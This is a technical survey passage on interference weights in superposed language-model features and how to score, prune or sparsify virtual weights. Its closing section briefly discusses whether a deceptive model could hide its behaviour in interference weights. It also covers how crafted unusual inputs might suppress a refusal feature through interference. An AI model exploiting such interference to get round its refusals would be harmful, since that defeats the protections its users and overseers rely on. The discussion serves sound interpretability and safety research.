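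These rankings filter interference because they use TWERA. But the researchers compared them only with descriptions that left out downstream features, not with a ranking by raw virtual weight. The experiment therefore shows that a feature's downstream connections carry useful information about its effects, but not how much of the improvement came from filtering by coactivation.

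## Measuring each weight by its effect on the output

ERA and TWERA measure how much a source contributes to its target, but that contribution may leave the model's predictions unchanged or make them worse. Turner, Wu and Batson scored virtual weights by how removing them changes the model's predictions. They used the one-layer transformer whose virtual weights they had written out in full to study which weights affect the output, which improve it, and how many the model can do without.

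### One layer, six families of weights

The transformer has a 256-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads and an MLP of 1,024 neurons. Its vocabulary has only 4,096 tokens, so it represents many words as several short tokens. The researchers trained it on a single pass through about 98 million tokens of English text and code.

They left out the normalisation layers that most transformers use to rescale the residual stream. Normalisation makes the strength of a connection depend on everything else in the stream. Without it, each linear route from one unit to another is a fixed product of matrices, so its virtual weight is exact on every input.

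A transcoder with 4,096 features replaces the MLP. The expanded model connects these features with the 4,096 tokens, the 1,024 token positions, and the logits of the 4,096 possible next tokens. The attention heads need two kinds of weight. One kind sets the scores for how strongly each token attends to earlier ones, and the other determines what a head passes on from a token it attends to.

| Family | What each weight connects | Number of weights |
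|---|---|---|
| Tokens to logits | A token or position to a possible next token | 21.0 million |
| Tokens to features | A token or position to a feature | 21.0 million |
| Features to logits | A feature to a possible next token | 16.8 million |
| Attention to logits | An attended token or position to a possible next token, for each head | 83.9 million |
| Attention to features | An attended token or position to a feature, for each head | 83.9 million |
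| Attention scores | An attending token or position to an attended one, for each head | 104.9 million |

The total is 331,350,016, and attention accounts for more than four fifths of it. The expanded model reproduces the transformer's predictions exactly because the researchers add back the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder misses. This correction isn't part of any virtual weight, so it has no score.

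### How much a weight changes the prediction

Suppose a source has activity s on some token, and its virtual weight to the logit of a possible next token j is w. The model converts the logits z into probabilities with the softmax function, p_k = e^(z_k) / Z, where Z is the sum of e^(z_k) over the whole vocabulary. Removing the weight lowers logit j by sw and leaves the other logits as they were. Z then changes by the factor

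r = 1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw)).

The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, in nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). Here it is the average, under the model's original probabilities, of log(old probability / new probability). That logarithm is log r for every token except j, and log r + sw for token j, so

divergence = log r + p_j · sw.

When sw is small, this is close to ½ · (sw)² · p_j(1 − p_j). Turner, Wu and Batson average this estimate over a large sample of text and call the result the weight's effectiveness:

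effectiveness = ½ · w² · E[s² · p_j(1 − p_j)].

The average does not depend on w, so the researchers collected it for every pair of source and target in a single pass over about 537 million tokens of text, then multiplied each average by w²/2.

Effectiveness differs from a score based on size because it includes the factor p_j(1 − p_j). If the rest of the model makes token j nearly impossible, p_j is close to zero and even a large weight has almost no effect on the output.

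For example, suppose a weight raises a token's logit by sw = 2 and the model gives that token a probability of 0.01. The effectiveness is ½ × 4 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198 nats per occurrence. The exact divergence uses r = 1 − 0.01 × 0.8647 = 0.99135, whose logarithm is −0.0087, and comes to 0.02 − 0.0087 = 0.0113 nats. The effectiveness is about 75% too high, which matters little for a score that varies by many powers of ten.

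The error is more serious for weights that strongly suppress a token. Suppose a weight lowers a token's logit by 8, reducing its probability from 23% to 0.01%. The exact divergence is 0.26 nats, but the estimate is 0.0032, about eighty times too small, because it uses the token's probability after the suppression.

Scores of this kind are much older than the study of superposition. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), Le Cun, Denker and Solla defined a parameter's saliency as the change in the training objective caused by deleting it, instead of assuming that a parameter's size indicates its importance. Testing every deletion would have taken far too long, so they estimated the change from the objective's second derivative. They checked the method on a network that recognises handwritten digits. Effectiveness applies the same idea to virtual weights.

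### Whether the change is an improvement

The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that was some token other than j, removing the weight changes the loss by log r. If it was j, the change is log r + sw. The weight's helpfulness is the average change:

helpfulness = E[log(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw · 1(j is the next token)].

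This is the removal test that Olah and colleagues applied to their toy models, in a form that doesn't require rerunning the model for each weight. The table gives both scores for a weight that adds 2 to a token's logit. The last two columns show how the loss changes if the weight is removed, depending on which token comes next.

| Probability of the token with the weight | Probability without it | Effectiveness | Exact divergence | Change in loss, another token comes next | Change in loss, this token comes next |
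|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 8 | 0.50 | 0.43 | −0.57 | +1.43 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 730 | 0.0198 | 0.0113 | −0.0087 | +1.99 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 7.4 million | 0.0000020 | 0.0000011 | −0.0000009 | +2.00 |

In the middle row, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.0087 whenever a token other than j comes next. If j never follows this source, the weight is purely harmful. But the weight helps about 230 times as much when j comes next as it hurts when another token does, so it is helpful on balance if j comes next more than about 0.43% of the time.

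Measuring a weight's helpfulness therefore takes a lot of data, because it is often a small difference between many slight losses and a few large gains. Turner, Wu and Batson used a billion tokens for their random samples of weights. In single batches of 16,384 tokens, even weights that clearly helped on average often did harm.

The two scores are closely related. Let q be the true frequency with which token j comes next in a given context. The average change in loss on removing the weight is log r + q · sw, which equals

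divergence + (q − p_j) · sw.

The divergence is never negative, so a weight that raises a token's logit can be harmful only where the model makes that token more probable than it should be. If training could adjust the weight independently of the others, this error would not last, because shrinking a harmful weight slightly would lower the loss. In the transformer, changing one virtual weight also changes many others, so training can leave a harmful weight in place if the others help more than it hurts.

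### "IN" followed by "utions"

The researchers illustrate this with the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which appears in capitals in the title of an academic paper. After the token "IN", the transformer correctly predicts "E". They split the logits into the contributions of the current token and its position, the attention heads, and the MLP. The token and position contributed most to " Mrs", the attention heads to "ely", and the MLP to "ATION". None of the three ranked "E" first, but it was the only continuation that all three scored fairly high.

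The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any logit goes to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training set. The weight can therefore only make the predictions worse. It does little harm, because the other contributions keep "utions" improbable. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". Turner, Wu and Batson believe this is the first time anyone has demonstrated an interference weight in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the training loss.

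Superposition is the most likely reason for such a large weight between two tokens that never occur together. Incomplete training could explain some other harmful weights, since the loss was still falling when the researchers stopped training.

Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness moved "utions" out of the top of the list. "T" came first and "E" second, and the other leading tokens were also capital letters or groups of capitals that could plausibly continue a word after "IN". Sorting by helpfulness gave largely the same top few tokens.

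Weights vary far more in effectiveness than in size. Across the weights from "IN", effectiveness spans ten orders of magnitude, and the median is 10,000 times smaller than the maximum. But there is no gap between effective and ineffective weights, so any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary.

### Where sorting helps and where it doesn't

For some features, the raw weights are already a good guide. For example, the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text go to the East Asian full stop and to the tokens for the first bytes of Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights suppress pieces of words in Latin script, such as " European" and " fran". The large positive weights are helpful, and sorting or filtering by effectiveness hardly changes which weights rank highest.

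A feature that responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, is harder to interpret. Its largest weights are to tokens in Arabic script and are ineffective or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves these tokens down the list, but the feature's most harmful weights remain mixed in with helpful ones of similar effectiveness. Effectiveness can't separate them because it squares the size of the effect, so it doesn't show whether the effect improves the prediction.

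A researcher who reads only the French feature's most effective weights would therefore describe what the feature does to the output, including its mistakes. To describe what the feature is useful for, the researcher would also need each weight's helpfulness. Calculating that takes little compute only for the families that end at a logit.

### Weights that end inside the network

A weight into a feature affects the output only through that feature. The researchers calculate how much the feature's activity would change without the weight, using the method described earlier for inhibition. The weight's effectiveness is half the square of that change, multiplied by the variance of the feature's logit weights under the model's probabilities. If a feature raised the logit of every likely token by the same amount, it would hardly change the probabilities, so weights into it would have almost no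 effectiveness.

Similarly, removing a weight in the attention scores shifts attention from some tokens to others, which affects the output only if those tokens contribute different things. The formula for these weights is more approximate. For example, it assumes that the shift in attention doesn't switch any feature on or off.

Weights into features and attention scores are generally less effective than weights into logits, but they show the same patterns. For example, one feature responds strongly to newlines in repeated blocks of declarations in computer code, and weakly to some other whitespace tokens. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, which suggests that it depends on a token's position. The weight from the newline token is weakly positive, and the strongest negative weights come from the whitespace tokens that the feature sometimes responds to.

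The position weights were misleading because the feature also receives input about positions through attention. In 271 sampled contexts, this input nearly cancelled the direct input. The regression slope between the two inputs was −0.993, and together they supplied at most about 30% of the input the feature needs to become active.

Sorting by effectiveness or helpfulness instead brought up the weights from the newline and other whitespace tokens, and these weights explain how the feature works. On both newlines and other whitespace, attention supplies evidence that the text is code, from tokens such as "public" and ");". The other whitespace tokens have negative weights, so they need much more of this evidence to activate the feature, and it responds almost only to newlines.

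### Strong effects are mostly helpful

To see whether these patterns hold across the whole model, Turner, Wu and Batson measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from the six families. A uniform random sample would contain very few of the most effective weights, so they chose weights evenly along a logarithmic scale of effectiveness rank.

The least effective weights had a helpfulness near zero, as expected. Those in the middle range were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Raw size showed a similar gap in only some families.

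The relation between the two scores suggests a reason. For small effects, the divergence grows with the square of sw, while the term that can make a weight harmful, (q − p_j) · sw, grows in proportion to sw. Suppose the model gives a token a probability of 0.01 in a context where the true frequency is 0.009. A weight that adds 2 to the logit has a divergence of 0.0113 and a penalty of 2 × 0.001 = 0.002, so it is helpful. A weight that adds only 0.1 has a divergence of 0.00005 and a penalty of 0.0001, so it is harmful. Slight errors in the model's probabilities can therefore determine whether a weak weight is helpful or harmful, but a weight with a large effect is harmful only if the model is badly wrong about its target.

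High effectiveness is therefore good evidence that a weight in this model is functional, and very low effectiveness is good evidence that it can be ignored on ordinary text. Effectiveness can't sort the weights in the middle range, where the French feature's harmful weights lie.

### Removing weights in bulk

The researchers also removed weights from the expanded model, from least to most effective, and measured the loss on held-out text. They compared the rise in loss with the rise from removing the smallest weights first.

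| Share of weights kept | Number kept | Effectiveness at the cut-off (nats) | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 9.1 × 10⁻¹² | 0.00015 |
| 30% | 99 million | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 million | 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.070 |

Guessing uniformly among 4,096 tokens gives a loss of ln 4,096 = 8.32 nats, and the trained transformer's loss on the test text is 3.38 nats, an improvement of 4.94. Removing 70% of the virtual weights loses about 0.2% of that improvement, and removing 85% loses about 1.4%. Keeping only 1% of them, roughly as many as the original transformer has parameters, badly damages the model.

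At every level of sparsity, effectiveness was a much better guide than size to which weights to remove. It was also better in every family except negative weights from features to logits. The underestimate for strong suppression may explain this exception, since a feature can be highly active and lower a token's logit by a large amount.

If the model's gain were divided equally among its weights, each weight's share would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ nats. In the last row of the table, each of the 282 million removed weights had an estimated effect of less than an eighteenth of that share, yet removing them together raised the loss by 0.07 nats. Removing only the 149 million least effective weights raised it by 0.00015 nats. Those 149 million weights are therefore negligible as a group, at least on average over ordinary text. The weights just above them matter slightly in total, although no single one does.

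The loss rose at each of the three levels of removal in the table, unlike in the toy network that *Matryoshka attribution* examined. This is not surprising, since ranking by effectiveness discards both helpful and harmful weights. A ranking by helpfulness might do better, but Turner, Wu and Batson found that it took too much computation to calculate for every weight, even in a model of this size.

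### Adding up the helpful and harmful effects

They instead drew a random sample of 7,765 weights from the whole table and measured the helpfulness of each over a billion tokens. About 47.6% of the weights had a positive average, 12.7% had no effect, and about 40% had a negative average. Many of these averages are too close to zero for their sign to be certain. Still, tens of percent of the sampled weights have a 95% confidence interval entirely above zero, which corresponds to tens of millions of weights in the whole table, while the model has only 2.9 million parameters.

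Statistical significance is a lenient test, because with a billion tokens even effects too small to matter can be significant. The researchers therefore also measured how few weights provide most of the benefit. In the sample, 2.43% of the weights account for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. These shares equal about 8 million and 45 million weights in the whole table.

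Losing even the last 1% or 10% of the total helpfulness matters. The sampled weights' positive helpfulness adds up to 1.44 × 10⁻⁴ nats. The sample contains about one in every 42,700 weights, so if it is representative, the total for the whole table is about 6.1 nats. Keeping 99% of this would lose 0.06 nats if the effects added, close to the 0.07 nats that the researchers measured when they kept the most effective 15% of weights. Keeping 90% would lose about 0.6 nats, an eighth of the model's total gain over uniform guessing.

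The harmful effects in the sample add up to 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ nats, about 8% of the helpful ones. Scaled up in the same way, they come to about 0.5 nats, as much as a tenth of the model's gain. But each measurement removes one weight while all the others stay in place, so we can't conclude that superposition worsens the loss by 0.5 nats, or that deleting every harmful weight would improve it by that much.

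Separate effects can't be added reliably. Subtracting 0.5 from the helpful total of 6.1 leaves 5.6 nats, more than the 4.94 nats that the whole model gains. Weights can interact in several ways that make the summed effects of removing each one separately too large or too small. Suppose that only two next tokens are possible and the loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)), where the margin is the correct token's logit minus the other's.

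| How two weights contribute to the margin | Sum of the two separate rises in loss | Rise in loss when both go |
|---|---|---|
| Each adds 2 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| One adds 3 and the other subtracts 3, while other weights add 2 | 1.07 | 0 |
| One activates a feature and the other carries the feature's effect to the logit, adding 2 | 1.13 | 0.57 |

When two weights support the same prediction, each can partly make up for losing the other, so their separate effects understate what the pair does. When two weights cancel, removing just one can have a large effect even though removing both has none. In the second row, the weight that adds 3 appears helpful by 1.19 nats and the one that subtracts 3 appears harmful by 0.12. The two position inputs to the newline feature are a real example of contributions that nearly cancel. In a chain of two weights, removing either one removes the whole effect, so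 adding their separate effects counts it twice.

All weights into features depend on weights from features to logits in this way, and attention scores depend on what the heads pass on. This double counting may be why the total is above 4.94 nats. Other interactions lower the total, so its being fairly close to 4.94 is not evidence that the effects are nearly additive.

Only about 190 weights in the sample account for 90% of the helpful total, so a different sample could give a noticeably different total. Measurement error inflates both the helpful and harmful totals, because a weight with no real effect still gets a small positive or negative average. This probably exaggerates the harmful total more, since it is much smaller.

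Effectiveness avoids the sampling problem because the researchers computed it for all 331 million weights. The total is about 5.2 nats, with 1.6 from negative weights. This total also double-counts chains, and the share from negative weights is probably too low because the estimate understates strong suppression.

Reliably measuring how much harm interference does would require removing harmful weights together. *Matryoshka attribution* points out that fully accounting for n interacting components would take a run for each of the 2ⁿ subsets. A learned ranking reduces this to finding one good ordering, but it still needs a score for each weight.

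### What a one-layer model leaves open

The expanded model remains dense even without the ineffective weights. Keeping 2% of the virtual weights would still leave about twice as many numbers as the original transformer has parameters. Turner, Wu and Batson think this might be worthwhile if nearly all of those numbers were easy to interpret, but they doubt a better score would make the model much sparser. They suspect the main obstacle is the choice of units, and that the same computation could be sparse if described in different units.

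Several of the transcoder's features respond to more than one thing, and the four attention heads probably do as well, so a weight may seem partly helpful and partly harmful only because the unit at one end mixes two properties. This doubt doesn't apply to the connection from "IN" to "utions", since tokens and logits can be identified without a dictionary. The researchers consider this family the clearest evidence that interference weights are real.

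The model also has only one MLP layer, so it lacks the connections that matter most in larger models, which are virtual weights from one transcoder feature to another. The results therefore don't directly describe the kind of weight that Ameisen and colleagues found hard to interpret. Errors in this model also can't build up over many layers. Larger models have normalisation layers, so the effect of a virtual weight depends on the input even when its source has the same activity.

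The computation required is a further obstacle. Effectiveness for weights into logits might be practical in larger models, but Turner, Wu and Batson say that neither score scales well to the other families in the most capable models. They still see a use for substitutes that take less computation, such as ERA and TWERA. In the one-layer model, a version of expected attribution agreed closely with effectiveness. But that version included corrections for inhibition and for attention scores, so the agreement is weaker support for the simpler scores that Ameisen and colleagues used.

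## Obtaining sparse connections by training or by a different decomposition

The filters described so far start from a finished model and a finished set of features, and even the best of them left the one-layer transformer with tens of millions of virtual weights. Researchers have also tried to obtain sparse connections directly, by training the model itself with very few weights, training a transcoder whose features have few connections, or splitting the model's weights into components instead of its activations into features.

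### Training a model with few weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code with most weights forced to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept shrank over the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

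The zeros give the residual stream preferred axes, since rotating it would generally make those weights nonzero. Individual coordinates can therefore carry meaning. Most virtual weights between neurons also become exactly zero. If one neuron writes to 4 of 2,048 coordinates and a later neuron reads from 4 chosen independently, the chance that they share a coordinate is about 4 × 4 / 2,048, or 0.8%.

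The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask that switches nodes on or off, where a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a neuron layer's or attention layer's access to one coordinate of the stream. A switched-off node stays at its average activation. The mask was trained to minimize both the task loss and the number of nodes kept. The circuit is the smallest set of nodes that reaches a loss of 0.15. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with similar overall loss.

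The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to locate the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses 9 of them. The other 32 may serve other tasks or do nothing useful, and we can't tell which from a circuit for one task.

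*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models.

Researchers can also use the circuits to predict a model's mistakes. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, one model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute this average, and the model did fail to close long nested lists correctly. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

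Making a model of a given size sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its text prediction. Widening the model while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed gives both smaller circuits and better prediction. A wider model has more possible positions for each nonzero weight, so each position carries more information, about 11 bits when one weight in 1,000 is nonzero compared with about 8 bits when one in 100 is. Gao and colleagues had not managed to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. In their more complex circuits, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

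The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that do this are about 16 times as fast as the rest of the chip combined. Gao and colleagues think weight-sparse models are unlikely to ever match the most capable dense ones.

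They therefore trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps called bridges that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark from double to single and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second test, on line endings in code, had a weaker effect. They suggest that such pairs could be used to study interference weights in dense models, but these two tests changed activations and did not compare weights.

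### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one on two tasks that required choosing a pronoun. On a third, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits looked readable, but several tests suggested that they did not describe what the models were doing:

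- Drori set a nonsense task in which the model should output "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.
- In one original model, an attention head looked back at the name to choose the pronoun. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every token, and the circuit relied on nodes that are active almost only on names.
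- Some nodes changed their meaning. One responded to male names in the original model and to female names in the pruned one.
- In another task, the correct pronoun matched the first of two names, and the two people in the pruning examples always had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not match the second name. On prompts where both people had the same gender, the original model gave the correct pronoun a probability of 0.81 on average, but many pruned circuits gave it almost none.

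Pruning can produce such results because it selects which contributions to keep. Suppose that replacing a male name with a female one makes each of 1,000 nodes change the logit difference between "is" and "when" by 0.2, with half of the nodes raising it and half lowering it. In the full network, these changes cancel. If the mask keeps only 30 nodes that all change the difference in the desired direction, it differs by 6 between male and female names. If it is +3 for one and −3 for the other, the pruned network picks the required token with 95% probability, although the full network has no mechanism for the task. Interference produces many small accidental effects, so the same risk applies to any method that searches for a subset of virtual weights with a low loss.

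Normalisation made this easier. Pruning shrinks the activations, and the final normalisation layer scales them back up, which amplifies the few contributions that remain. When Drori held the normalisation scales at their original values, the circuits became much larger, and they generalised better in one model and worse in another.

These tests do not directly refute Gao and colleagues' circuits. Drori set deleted nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Drori thinks that averages might have been more faithful, but would have taken around 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues had also checked that deleting a circuit's nodes from the full model ruined its performance on the task, though they acknowledge that their circuits fail stricter tests. Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but draws no conclusion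 about weight-sparse training.

### Transcoders with few connections

Drori had also tried to make the connections sparse in a replacement for an ordinary dense model. *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes the problem as a long tail of weak connections, where a feature is only slightly sensitive to each connection but their combined effect can be large.

The method gives every virtual weight a mask entry of 0 or 1. A feature's input is the sum, over earlier features, of mask entry × virtual weight × activity. The mask is the same for every model input, so two features are either always connected or never connected. Olah and colleagues had proposed a similar mask for features that were already trained. This method trains the mask and the features together, so the features can change to need fewer connections.

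Each training step runs the transcoders twice, once on the model's true activations and once using only the connections the mask keeps. The loss penalises reconstruction errors in both runs, differences between the two, and the number of connections kept. The first run stops the sparse version from drifting towards a different way of computing the same output. The masked version still uses the original model's attention patterns and normalisation scales, so it doesn't explain how the model computes those patterns.

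In the six-layer model Pythia-70M, allowing more connections reduced the reconstruction error. But even with many connections, the error stayed above that of ordinary transcoders, because each layer received slightly wrong output from the layers before it. Many features also never became active, as happened in ordinary transcoders trained the same way. At about 100 connections per feature, the features and connections often made sense. Drori doubted that they gave much more insight than the largest virtual weights of ordinary transcoders, and expected a clear gain only below about 20 connections per feature.

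Unlike ERA and TWERA, a trained mask can keep a connection that always silences its target, since removing it would let the target become active and raise the error. However, the mask needs an entry for every pair of features, which is impractical for large models. To save memory, Drori suggests considering only about 1,000 candidates per feature, chosen by how often features are active together. Like ERA and TWERA, this would discard connections that always silence their targets.

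Some connections exist only because of how the dictionary divides up the input. A dictionary may have separate features for elephants, lizards and cats but none for animals in general. If 100 such features each affect the same 20 later features in the same way, the table contains 2,000 connections. With one "animal" feature in between, 120 would be enough, 100 into it and 20 out of it.

### Splitting the weights into components

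Parameter decomposition splits the model's own weights into pieces, whereas a transcoder replaces part of the model with a different function. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) treats all of a network's parameters as one long vector and looks for component vectors that meet three aims. The components should add up to the original parameters (faithfulness), as few as possible should be needed on any one input (minimality), and each should involve as few layers as possible, with matrices of as low a rank as possible (simplicity).

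Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters on an input, then trains the highest-ranked few to reproduce the network's output on their own. It recovered the individual features of Elhage and colleagues' toy network. But every component is as large as the whole network, and researchers have to guess in advance how many components an input needs.

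To reduce computation, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split each weight matrix into rank-one matrices, each the outer product of two vectors. Each rank-one matrix reads from one direction and writes to another. In Olah's calculation, the connections stored in a compressed matrix are also rank-one matrices, so the method in effect tries to recover them from their sum. There can be more rank-one matrices than the weight matrix has rows or columns, as superposition requires.

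A small network learns to predict the importance g of each piece on each input, from 0 to 1. Training multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1, requires the output to stay the same, and penalises high values of g. The random multipliers expose the cancellations that caused errors in Drori's pruning. If two pieces contribute +3 and −3, deleting both changes nothing, but keeping 90% of one and 20% of the other leaves 2.7 − 0.6 = 2.1, so the method can't assign low importance to both.

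These methods first worked only on toy networks, and *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the second to small transformers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then decomposed all the attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It added an adversary that searches for the strengths at which the unimportant pieces damage the output most. The resulting decomposition had 9,972 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token. The table gives the loss for different choices of which pieces to run. The last column gives the share of its training computation that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

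| Pieces included | Loss | Share of training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

This method raised the loss less than transcoders did with the same number of active units. The advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the transcoders on the same kind of objective, but they then did worse when tested on a different objective.

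Splitting the weights into pieces leaves the connections between them dense. Pieces in different layers are still connected through the residual stream, which has 768 dimensions in this language model. Random directions there typically overlap by 0.036, so nearly every virtual weight between pieces is nonzero. In the pentagon network, a perfect decomposition would have one component per feature, and the component for feature 2 would still respond to feature 1 with a strength of 0.31. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* therefore predicts similar interference between the components these methods produce.

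The decomposition adds a judgement of which pieces matter on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish how strongly the activations drive a piece from how important the piece is to the output, and note that superposition causes interactions beyond the important ones. The 205 important pieces at a token form about 21,000 pairs, compared with about 50 million for all the pieces in use. An attribution graph restricts connections in a similar way, but a piece, unlike a single virtual weight, can be removed by editing the model's weights. Bushnaq and colleagues edited the weights by hand in this way to change how their model predicts emotions.

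Removing some combinations of the unimportant pieces does harm. After 20 steps of adversarial search, the output diverged from the original model's by 0.83 nats, and after 160 steps by 25 nats, at which point the model no longer made sensible predictions. Suppose removing each of about 9,800 unimportant pieces shifts a logit by a tiny amount e, with a random sign. Removing them all typically shifts it by about 99e, but an adversary that removes only the pieces whose shifts have the same sign shifts it by about 4,900e. Some of these failures may therefore come from accumulated noise, even if the decomposition is correct. Bushnaq and colleagues do not consider complete robustness desirable.

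### Whether better units would make the weights sparse

Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that the choice of units keeps the one-layer model dense. They suggest that the model may group tokens by language or part of speech. For example, tokens that end a word may lead to tokens that begin one. If 1,000 tokens can end a word and 1,000 can begin one, a table of token-to-token weights needs a million entries to express this rule, while one unit for "the word has ended" would need only 2,000 connections. Each of the million weights could be helpful on its own, so no score that judges weights one at a time would remove them.

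There is good evidence that part of the density arises in this way. The one-layer model has far more helpful virtual weights than parameters, so many of them must repeat the same information. The animal features in sparse transcoders are another example. A better score than effectiveness would also help little, because the share of weights that measurably improve the predictions is about as large as the share that can't be removed using effectiveness without making the predictions much worse.

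But the repetition shows only that a shorter description exists, and the original parameters are already one. It doesn't show that any description is both short and readable. Some of the computation may also be dense in any units. Gao and colleagues gave their sparse models one dense table, which adds a score for each possible next token given the current one, so that the sparse weights would not have to store how often tokens follow one another. With their vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. It is easy to interpret, but much of it may be arbitrary facts about particular pairs of tokens, which no regrouping would shorten. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

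One dictionary's failure can't refute the hypothesis, because another set of units might do better, but repeated failures would count against it. In the one-layer model's current units, it takes about 45 million weights to account for 99% of the total helpfulness. If dictionaries with less splitting, parameter components, and units trained for few connections all needed similar numbers, the density would more likely be a property of the computation than of the units. The comparison should use the number of connections rather than their share of the table, because a larger dictionary lowers the share without shortening the explanation.

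In the pentagon example, the units were the right ones, but the weight from feature 3 to the target was helpful only because it partly corrected an error in another weight. A more direct test would be to count the helpful weights in a toy network with known connections, like Olah and colleagues' second toy model, where only about 205 of 16,384 possible connections are real. If many times that number were helpful, such corrections would be common, and a dense set of helpful weights in a language model would not be evidence that its units are wrong.

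## When interference changes behaviour: unusual inputs, attacks and fine-tuning

A researcher who leaves interference weights out of an explanation assumes that they don't affect the behaviour in question. On ordinary text this can be a good approximation. Turner, Wu and Batson removed the 149 million least effective virtual weights from their transformer, and the loss rose by only 0.00015 nats. The assumption is harder to justify for inputs unlike the training data, inputs designed to cause errors, and models that have since been trained further.

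### The case for ignoring interference

Olah and colleagues call interference weights "essentially noise". The weights do connect features in the model, but they don't lower the loss, and training would remove most of them if it could adjust every virtual weight separately. Olah and colleagues suggest that whether these weights matter for safety depends on the researcher's goal, and that an analysis of alignment should mainly consider functional weights.

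The note only outlines this argument, but it can be extended. A model that systematically deceived its users would have to recognise when to deceive them, keep track of what they believe and choose its statements accordingly. This takes many connections that work together on many inputs, and training builds such connections by strengthening weights that lower the loss. Interference weights were independent between two copies of a toy network trained from different seeds, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if weights like these formed a circuit for deception.

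Olah and colleagues also write that the claim "warrants serious scrutiny". They think it is quite likely true, or at least that interference matters much less for alignment than functional weights do. The weaker version would help researchers decide what to study first, but it would not support a claim that a model never behaves in a certain way.

The argument is also weaker when interference acts on a functional circuit. Suppose a model has a feature that makes it refuse dangerous requests, and a researcher lists every functional weight that suppresses this feature. An unusual input might still suppress it through interference from many unrelated features. The researcher would be right about what the refusal feature does, but would have an incomplete account of when it operates.

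### What an average loss leaves out

The removal test that identifies functional weights averages over text like the training data. If two features never occur together in that text, the weight between them has almost no effect on the average, however large it is. Training therefore does little to shrink the weight, and the test doesn't show what the weight would do on an input where both features are active.

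Rare combinations cause nearly the same problem. Suppose an interference weight raises the loss by 10 nats on one token in a billion. On average it adds 10⁻⁸ nats per token, less than the 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ nats that each weight of the one-layer transformer would contribute if all contributed equally. Even a careful measurement could therefore make the weight look negligible, and a sample of text may not include the harmful token.

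For many purposes that classification would be correct, since an error on one token in a billion seldom matters. It does matter if someone can find the input that causes the error and use it repeatedly, or if the safety check is meant to rule out rare failures.

### Typical and worst-case sums

The earlier formula for noise on a single input assumes that the active features have no systematic relation to the target, the feature being read. With 4,096 dimensions and 200 active features of strength 1, it gives a typical disturbance of 0.22. The sum is much larger if the active features are the 200, out of a million, that overlap most with the target. Their overlaps average about 3.8 standard deviations above zero, or 0.059, so together they add 200 × 0.059, or about 12, to the target's reading, which would normally be 1 when the target is active.

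The 200 features need not come from the whole dictionary to cause a large disturbance.

| Number of features available | Disturbance from the 200 with the largest overlaps |
|---|---|
| 200 (no choice) | typically 0.22, positive or negative |
| 400 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 |
| 10,000 | 7.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 12 |

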